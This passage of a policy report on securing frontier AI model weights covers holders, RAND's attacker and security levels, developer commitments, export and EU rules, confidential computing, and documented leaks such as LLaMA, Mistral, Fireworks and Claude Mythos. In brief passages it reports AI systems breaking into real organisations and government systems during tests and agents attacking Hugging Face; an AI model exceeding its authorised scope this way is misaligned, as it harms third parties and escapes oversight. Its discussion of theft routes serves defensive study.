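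Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model can now reach some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. Los Alamos probably guards the model well if it guards such data, although it let classified papers end up in a trailer park in 2006. Its copy is now somewhat less useful to a thief because OpenAI has newer models. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was offering American agencies its GPT-5.6 models. The agencies use them through ChatGPT Enterprise, a hosted service approved under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products, so they have accounts but not the weights.

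The defence department's arrangement lies somewhere between the two. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models on classified networks, but only in the cloud. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps control of the models' safeguards and that its own security-cleared staff stay involved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, the models will not run in "edge" environments such as autonomous weapons. OpenAI wanted this limit so that it could enforce restrictions on military use, but the limit also keeps the weights off equipment that an enemy might capture. The classified cloud must still contain a copy of the weights, since a model cannot run without them.

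It is less clear whether the Gulf monarchies hold frontier model weights. In 2025 OpenAI and several American partners announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, to be built by the Abu Dhabi company G42. That November, Microsoft wrote that the chips it had already sent to the Emirates were running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Any model that runs on those chips must have its weights on them, at least in encrypted form. Microsoft operates the machines, and there is no public evidence that the Emirati or Saudi government can read the weights of a leading American model.

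Smaller and later developers include Mistral in France and Z.AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. They publish many of their models, but only the developer holds a model before its release, and some models are never released. A developer a few months behind the leaders may therefore hold an unreleased model nearly as useful to a criminal as the leaders' models, possibly with a much smaller security team.

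The number of such developers may well grow. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite a finding that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a language model that only a giant company could train would need an eighth of the computing power two years later. They cite this because they are concerned about theft of the methods, but it also means that more organisations become able to build any given capability, and then have to guard it, even if nobody steals anything.

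### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND (2024) offers the most detailed public method for judging whether a holder could keep a particular attacker out. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 by the count in the report's conclusion), including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insiders. With their help, it listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It listed an attack if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

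The experts then estimated how feasible each method was, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for five classes of attacker. The researchers call these classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and define them by the people, time and money an attacker has. Each of the five security levels should stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Size of the operation | Who might manage it | Level meant to stop it |
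|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or strong groups making a modest effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with less money but sensitive access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
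| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

SL3 is the important level for the weak-link question because a holder that actually meets it should stop nearly all criminals and terrorists, and only a state could expect to succeed. A holder at SL2 should stop most opportunists but remains exposed to a determined criminal group. RAND also left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Soviet planners also overlooked insiders when they designed their sites to keep strangers out.

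Terrorists could afford an OC3 operation. In the 1990s, al-Qaeda agreed to pay $1.5 million for a cylinder of supposed uranium, which is more than the OC3 budget. Finding ten experienced hackers willing to work for a terrorist group would be much harder, but the group could instead pay criminals or recruit one employee.

To reach SL3, a holder keeps the weights in a few central places, gives few people access, and makes those people work through software that lets them use the model but not copy it. It watches for unusual behaviour, runs a programme against insider threats and hires outsiders to test its defences. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one mistake does not expose the weights. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world, except when serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody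 could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The size of the weights helps the defender. Frontier models in 2024 took up terabytes, far more data than the answers they produce. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and its holder lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that store it (both figures are invented), copying the whole model through that connection would take at least 200 days, which gives the holder time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously hamper legitimate work.

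The expert scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so they don't measure how likely an attack on an SL3 holder is to succeed. But the experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, than about states, so RAND's estimates are most reliable for the attackers that matter here.

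Each score refers to a single operation. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, twenty independent operations would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A holder that many criminal groups try to rob can therefore face a high overall risk of theft even when the score is low.

RAND also warned that feasibility could change, and AI is one reason to expect that. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in secure American government computer systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner's account is secondhand, and the Associated Press's source was an anonymous official. If a model can do even part of what Warner described, ten criminals with access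 to it might manage work that RAND assigned to a hundred specialists. SL3 would then stop fewer of the attackers it was designed to stop. The test is also a reason to doubt that weights are safe just because they are on a classified network.

### What the developers have promised

Several developers have published frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more dangerous. They state their targets in different terms, so the targets are hard to compare.

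Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect the weights from criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees. It did not cover states that singled out the company, and shortly before applying it Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. The target was therefore close to SL3 for outsiders but weaker for insiders. The measures Anthropic announced included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, a kind of control RAND's experts had disagreed about.

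Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The stated minimum for the models most useful to terrorists therefore did not cover insiders, though Google's actual defences may be much better than SL2. The framework also recommended some measures for the whole industry on weakest-link grounds, because one company's security does society little good if others with equally capable models do not match it.

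xAI's 2025 framework claimed enough security to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. OpenAI's framework of the same year did not define its goal by a type of attacker. It listed controls that highly capable models would need, such as strict management of access and regular checks by outside auditors. For models in its most dangerous category, Meta promised protection against theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording leaves Meta free to decide that a measure costs too much.

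DeepSeek had published no comparable target by the end of 2025. This matters less for a developer that gives its models away than it would for Anthropic, but it still matters before a model is released and for any model the developer decides is too dangerous to publish.

These frameworks change often, and a company can lower its security target as well as raise it. The 2025 versions suggest what each developer then thought it could reasonably promise, but they do not guarantee its practices in late 2026. Anthropic and xAI aimed to stop roughly the attackers that matter most for terrorism and crime, so if they meet their targets, outsiders would probably find it easier to steal weights from a partner or a smaller rival.

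### Who checks

Bunn found that nuclear managers were satisfied with their security whether or not it was good, and there is no reason to think AI companies are better judges of their own. Outside auditors have certified many of these companies under general information security standards such as ISO 27001. The auditors check that a company manages its risks systematically, so a certificate is useful evidence of basic competence, but they do not test whether ten experienced criminals with a million dollars could steal the weights. No major developer is publicly known to have passed an independent audit against RAND's levels.

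The lack of such audits partly reflects a lack of agreed methods. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. The specialists ranked ways to assess and audit the security of AI companies seventh in importance. They ranked standards for the most demanding kind of test, in which hired experts play the attacker, second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits, and two of them own part of the company. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and had independent reviewers look for bias. Even so, the ranking is better evidence that the methods were still immature in 2026 than it is of the exact priority audits deserve.

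Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were more cautious, writing in the same year that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels. They specialise in the subject and had consulted people from the industry, yet they were unsure about even these basic measures, which suggests that outsiders can verify very little.

Outsiders know less about AI companies' defences than American auditors learned about the defences at Russian nuclear sites. A company has good reasons to keep the details secret, but it could let an auditor see them and publish only the verdict.

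### Whether the rules reach a weak holder

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a short-lived rule on exporting model weights, the AI diffusion rule, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting their weights to most countries would have required a licence. Companies based in the United States or in 18 favoured allies would have had an easier route if they met security conditions where they stored the weights. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published one, because there was little point in guarding them when thieves could already download the best published model.

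The rule was the closest any government had come to treating foreign copies of weights somewhat like exported fissile material, with conditions on how the recipient guards them. It never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule because it burdened American companies and offended friendly countries.

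The rule would have been hard to enforce even if it had survived. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. A customs officer can open a crate of chips but would not see weights crossing a border over the internet. However, the rule would have given lawful exporters a strong reason to check their foreign partners' security, and most cloud companies would rather obey such a rule than lose their licences.

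In June 2026, the American government limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. According to Blaze News, Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling the model. The episode illustrates the advantage of keeping weights with the developer, because a government order could take effect at once for everyone who used the model through Anthropic. It would have achieved much less if foreign partners had already held readable copies. But limiting who may use a model does not set a standard for the places that store it.

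The later Gulf agreements put their conditions mainly on chips. In November 2025 the American commerce department approved the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, if the companies met strict security and reporting requirements. The government has not published the full requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover weights, staff vetting or only the diversion of chips to China. Conditions on chips can still protect weights indirectly, because a model is harder to steal from a data centre whose operators can account for every chip and keep intruders out.

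RAND's security levels mostly assume that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly from far away. RAND notes that a holder in a partner state has a much harder task if that state's own intelligence service is willing to use state power against organisations on its soil. The main danger is that the government steals the weights, but this also matters for terrorism and crime if it then guards its copy badly.

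The EU's AI Act regulates the developer rather than the export. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule. The duty covers any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so it reaches some smaller and later developers that no American rule does.

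The law does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets a more specific standard, which is to protect unreleased weights at least against outside non-state actors and insiders. That is close to RAND's SL3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that did not sign must still obey the law, but they can choose how to show that their security is adequate.

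Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The requirement does not cover smaller companies that train very capable models, the kind of holder most likely to have neglected security.

None of these laws clearly covers every holder of frontier model weights. The European duty falls on the developer, which can pass it on to a cloud company by contract but may find it harder to do so with a foreign government. Government laboratories follow their own secrecy rules, which were written to protect information. These rules may be very strict and still not cover the particular ways someone could copy a model.

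### More copies or better guards

Sharing weights with partners is risky because each partner that holds a readable copy adds buildings, software, contractors and employees through which the weights could be stolen. RAND lists less secure additional copies among the ways a thief could succeed, and notes that a holder with otherwise comprehensive defences can still lose its weights through one. Even at SL2, RAND considers it critical to gather the copies into a small number of controlled systems.

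Giving partners access to the weights raises the risk of insider theft. As an invented example, suppose 30 people at a developer can reach the weights, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing them. The yearly chance of a theft is then about 0.3%. If four partners each give another 30 people the same access, the chance rises to about 1.5%. Some of RAND's experts wanted developers to cut the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. A developer that limits its own staff's access this strictly gains little if its partners don't do the same.

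The opposing argument is that a large cloud provider may guard weights better than a small developer can. A handful of cloud companies employ large security teams, design much of their own equipment and have defended banks and governments for years. RAND notes that organisations gain various protections just by using modern cloud providers, and that those with modest security budgets do better to use established products than to build their own. A small developer that moves its only copy of the weights from an office server to a large cloud probably reduces the risk that criminals will steal them, even though another company now holds them.

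The two arguments mostly concern different decisions, because moving a developer's only copy of its weights to a better-secured host may remove a weak link, while adding a copy elsewhere may create one. Concentration also carries a risk, as a failure at a cloud company that serves several developers could expose all their models at once. For protection against criminals and terrorists, a large cloud company still looks like the better choice, since they are the attackers its ordinary defences are most likely to stop.

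Confidential computing could reduce the conflict between the arguments by letting a partner run a model that it cannot read. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the file before using it, and at that moment the machine's operator might be able to copy it. A chip built for confidential computing sets aside a protected area that even the operator's software cannot inspect. The process works roughly as follows:

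1. The developer sends the partner encrypted weights and keeps the key.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of which hardware and software it is running. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer put into the chip.
3. The developer checks the statement and, if it is satisfied, sends the key directly to the protected area.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and returns only the model's answers.

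With this method, the partner's 30 authorised employees in the example would no longer have readable weights to steal. If the developer stopped trusting the partner, it could also refuse to send the key again, leaving the partner with a file it could not use.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though they differed on which security measures mattered most. The technology was not ready for production when RAND reported in mid-2024, but products have appeared since. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres, with confidential computing on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic published a design for running models this way with Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues still ranked it fourth among the field's most important priorities in 2026,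 so its use was evidently far from complete. Companies seldom disclose which of their hosted models have this protection, and no public information shows whether the copy at Los Alamos does.

The protection also depends on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and on the software inside the protected area being free of serious mistakes. Academic researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware, especially against someone who has physical possession of the machine, as a partner does. A criminal who bribes a night-shift technician would probably lack the skill to exploit these weaknesses, but a state that owns the building might have it. Confidential computing is therefore a more convincing defence against the insiders and criminals in OC3 than against the government of the country where the data centre stands.

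The eighth item on the list in *AI Security Priorities* is a tamper-proof module for weights, meant to close part of this gap. Banks already use sealed devices that store secret keys and erase them if anyone opens the case. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI, with an interface that would let a model answer questions but give no one a way to extract the weights. A bank's device protects a key that fits on one line of text, whereas a frontier model fills terabytes and runs across many chips at high speed. Engineers would have to build the module on a much larger scale without making the model too slow to sell.

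## Recorded leaks from AI developers, partners and contractors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that no theft of an AI model's weights had been confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025. By then, however, complete weights had leaked at least twice from companies that meant to control who had them. Each company had sent the weights to trusted outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on. There is no sign of a break-in at either company. Whether such a leak counts as theft depends partly on the definition, but the developer loses control of the model either way.

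The better-documented leaks and breaches vary a good deal in what got out and who was holding it:

| Case | What outsiders got or could reach | Who was holding it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Trade secrets about chips and data centres | Developer | Google learned that an employee was running a company in China |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | Developer | Journalists reported it in 2024 |
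| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Complete weights | Probably an approved recipient | Someone posted the weights |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Complete weights of an older model, compressed | Early-access customer | Someone posted the weights |
| xAI, March–April 2025 | Access to at least 60 private models | Developer | An outside security firm found the key online |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Contact details of OpenAI's API customers | Contractor | Mixpanel noticed the intrusion |
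| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | Contractor | Bloomberg reported it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Host of other developers' models | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' data, credentials and incomplete weights | Host of other developers' models | Fireworks noticed misuse of its credentials |

Some of these leaks involved data that doesn't help anyone run a model. Mixpanel analysed web traffic for OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that an intruder took names, email addresses and rough locations. A criminal could use these to write a convincing fraudulent message to a developer.

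Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack described in the disclosure during a test, so the case is little evidence of what human thieves want.

### LLaMA and the Mistral leak

Meta announced a family of four language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and users spread them through a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process. The leak most likely came from an approved recipient, but nobody has publicly identified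 the source.

Meta had sent readable weights to a large number of people whom it knew mainly through an application form. If a hypothetical 1,000 recipients each had a one in 500 chance of passing a model on, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If vetting reduced each recipient's chance to one in 5,000, the overall chance would still be about 18%.

The weights worked outside Meta, and within about two weeks of the announcement a programmer had the smallest model running on an ordinary laptop. Two American senators complained to Meta in June that it had done too little to prevent misuse, but the following month Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. No serious attack is publicly known to have depended on the leaked models. They were much less capable than today's models and well behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released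 the same month as the leak.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, and hobbyists who tested it noticed that it behaved much like models from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it.

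Mensch played down the leak, describing the model as an old one that Mistral had given to a few customers so they could start work quickly. Mistral had made it by further training Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely so that it would fit on cheaper machines, usually with a small loss of quality. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the copy, and Mensch suggested instead that the user credit the company. Mistral did not name the customer, and there is no public record of a prosecution.

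A watermark may help a developer identify which customer leaked a model, and fear of exposure might deter an employee who wants to keep their job. But a watermark doesn't help recover the file, and it would do little to deter a thief who never intended to publish it.

In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through a recipient, and the developer may have guarded its own copy well. The leakers needed no buyer because they released the weights publicly. However, Meta and Mistral had chosen to hand out readable copies because they did not consider these models very dangerous. A developer that thought a model could help build weapons would presumably share it more cautiously, so the two leaks are weak evidence of how often its partners would fail to protect it.

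### Incomplete weights at Fireworks AI

The closest case to a confirmed theft of weights since December 2025 was at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it began notifying customers the next day. A second intrusion followed on 24 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it to reach those machines and run their own work on them.

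In its first notice, Fireworks said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company's November update acknowledged that intruders had reached some customers' datasets, credentials and incomplete model weights. The Russian business outlet Инк also lists weights among the compromised data, without calling them incomplete. The reports disagree on which of the two intrusions exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, links partly built models to the first intrusion and says the attackers reached tens of thousands of files in the second.

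None of these accounts names the models. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models and versions that customers have adapted from them, so the exposed files were probably not part of a closed frontier model. An incomplete copy might be useless, since a model generally needs all its weights to work. But companies often adapt an open-weight model by adding a small set of extra weights, and a partial copy containing those could be quite useful, because the thief could download the rest lawfully. The public accounts also leave unclear whether anyone took the weights or only gained access to them.

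With those reservations, in October 2026 a company publicly confirmed for the first time that criminals had broken in and reached private weights. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a complete closed frontier model this way.

The intruders' route fits the weak-link argument rather well. A third company held copies of the models, and a fourth ran some of the third company's machines, so the intruders did not have to get past the security of the developers or of the companies that had adapted the models. The damage also spread well beyond AI. Uber had to warn nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their personal details, Инк reports. The programming company Cursor said the attacker had obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, and later used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension.

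Investigators attributed the first intrusion to a well-known criminal group that was after money. Nobody has publicly identified the group behind the second. That group ran an unauthorised workload on someone else's machines, which suggests that it wanted computing power or credentials and that the weights may have been a by-product.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

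One member of the group worked for an outside contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group also had to guess where the model was running. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, writes that it did so using information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, a company that supplies people to help train AI. The intruders at Mercor had exploited an earlier compromise of LiteLLM, a software tool that Mercor used, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's exposure therefore depended partly on the security of LiteLLM's developer, a company it may never have dealt with.

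The group reportedly used Mythos regularly for ordinary jobs such as building websites and avoided anything related to cyberattacks, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. The evidence that the group did nothing harmful is weaker, because it came from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and anyone close to the group had reason to make its conduct sound innocent.

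The group gained unauthorised access to Mythos, but nobody has reported that it copied the weights. Bloomberg said the members still had access when it published its story. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Tom's Hardware says the group may also have had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. No findings from Anthropic's inquiry are publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell how many people used Mythos, what they asked it or when their access ended.

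For about two weeks, a group of curious outsiders used a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who thought that a lack of first-rate monitoring would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. His criticism of the monitoring is fair, but keeping the weights away from the contractor still mattered, because Anthropic could not have cut off a group that had its own copy.

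David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a random online forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. This is plausible, but he offered no evidence. The known leak came from a contractor that needed access for its work, not from one of the 40 companies. A developer could overlook such a contractor when counting the organisations it had chosen to trust.

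Developers also make similar mistakes without any partner or contractor being involved. In early 2025, an xAI employee accidentally published a key that gave access to the company's unreleased models, some of them apparently adapted to data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that GitGuardian, a firm that searches for exposed passwords and keys, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when the firm alerted xAI's security team directly. The leak lasted about four times as long as the reported Mythos access. It is not publicly known whether anyone misused the key.

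### What the insiders wanted

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but they did not include a model. Prosecutors said that while still at Google he took a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, at roughly $14,800 a month, and then founded another. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

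Ding's files were valuable to someone planning a large computing centre in China, but a terrorist group or a gang of fraudsters would have had almost no use for them. Such groups would also have little use for much of what other AI engineers could sell, which is one reason that lawsuits over AI secrets usually involve a rival company. In a 2025 civil suit, for instance, xAI alleged that an engineer had taken confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. No public prosecution has involved an insider who passed model weights to terrorists or criminals.

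Ding, much like Smirnov at Podolsk, used access that came with his job and took a little at a time over months. Neither needed to be a skilled thief. Smirnov stole because he was short of money, whereas Ding already had a well-paid job and wanted to lead a company. A modest bribe would probably tempt few senior engineers at an AI developer, but it might work better on a contractor or a technician, and the Mythos case suggests that such a person can have useful access.

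The Mistral leaker and the Mythos group apparently acted out of enthusiasm for new models rather than for money or revenge. That motive has no counterpart in the nuclear cases. Personnel checks that look for debts, grievances and extremist views would miss such people. However, they would probably be easier to deter than a spy if they understood that they could lose their jobs for sharing access.

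Another difference is that nobody has identified a genuine end-user for the stolen Soviet uranium, whereas access to AI models already has a criminal market. Greig describes research by Google's security teams on "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who sell it. Victims' bills have exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. Fireworks linked its own breaches to this wave of attacks. Most of the customers presumably want cheap use of ordinary commercial models, so the trade is not evidence of demand for stolen frontier weights. But a thief who had weights to sell would know where to start looking for a middleman.

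Google caught Ding when he tried to profit from what he had taken, much as the Russian authorities caught the Sevmorput thieves. The company searched his past network activity only after learning, in late 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. He had finished most of his copying more than six months earlier.

### What an empty record can prove

The known leaks of complete weights came to light because the leakers published them. A criminal group that stole a model for its own use, or an insider who sold a single copy privately, would have good reason to stay quiet. The nuclear record is similarly biased toward amateurs, but a stocktake can reveal missing nuclear material, while it can't reveal that a file has been copied. The only trace may be a record of unusual network traffic, which someone would have to find and interpret.

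A company can miss an incident in its own records even after an extensive search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth intrusion from January. The company found it in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These were intrusions by an AI model, not leaks, but a developer trying to find out whether someone had secretly copied its weights would face the same difficulty with less evidence.

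Companies can also keep the breaches they discover secret. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that no customer data was involved and that the hacker was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government, but leaks to private individuals are among those this report covers.

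Politicians have had limited success in getting more information. In August 2026 dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent security lapses. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office, complained that both companies had provided some information but that neither had been as open as the members had asked. Fireworks told its customers fairly promptly, but its first account was wrong about access to models, the most important point here, because the company had not yet detected any.

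The absence of a publicly confirmed theft should give little comfort, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 organisations have each held frontier weights for three years, making 60 holder-years, with no publicly confirmed theft. If each holder had a 5% chance per year of losing its weights, and every theft became public, the chance of seeing no thefts would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so it would be reasonable to think the true risk was lower. But if only one theft in four became public, a yearly risk of 20% per holder would give the same 5% chance. The clean record is therefore evidence against frequent, visible theft, but it cannot show whether security was good or thefts went unnoticed or unannounced.

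The record also covers a short period in which criminals had less reason to steal model weights. The models of 2023 could do much less for them than those of 2026, and for many purposes a published model was nearly as good as a stolen one. A lack of recorded thefts by criminals in that period is therefore weak evidence that the weights were well secured.

No public body collects reports of stolen weights the way the IAEA collects reports of lost nuclear material. The IAEA's list is incomplete, but researchers can compare it with court cases and press reports to find what is missing. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news stories and focus on harm done by AI systems, so a theft that no journalist has heard about is unlikely to appear in them.

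New laws may fill part of the gap. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office, though the reports are not public. California requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, which is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. It counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, which would exclude a theft by criminals who had not yet hurt anyone with the model.

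## Easier routes to the same AI capability

A criminal who fails to steal a frontier model can download a weaker one the same day, open an account with the developer, or wait for a published model to become as capable. Highly enriched uranium has no lawful public source, so a terrorist group that fails to steal it from one store has to find another.

### How far published models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available by then and measured the time since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025,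 was three months.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2, slightly below the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Such scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous test. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the average lag would rise to six months.

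Many criminals care more about hacking than about general ability. The most detailed comparison of open and closed models at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from those suited to a technical person who knew little about hacking to those that called for at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

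AISI also tested models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Other estimates are similar. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, from October 2026, for Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3.

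| Who measured | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
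| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

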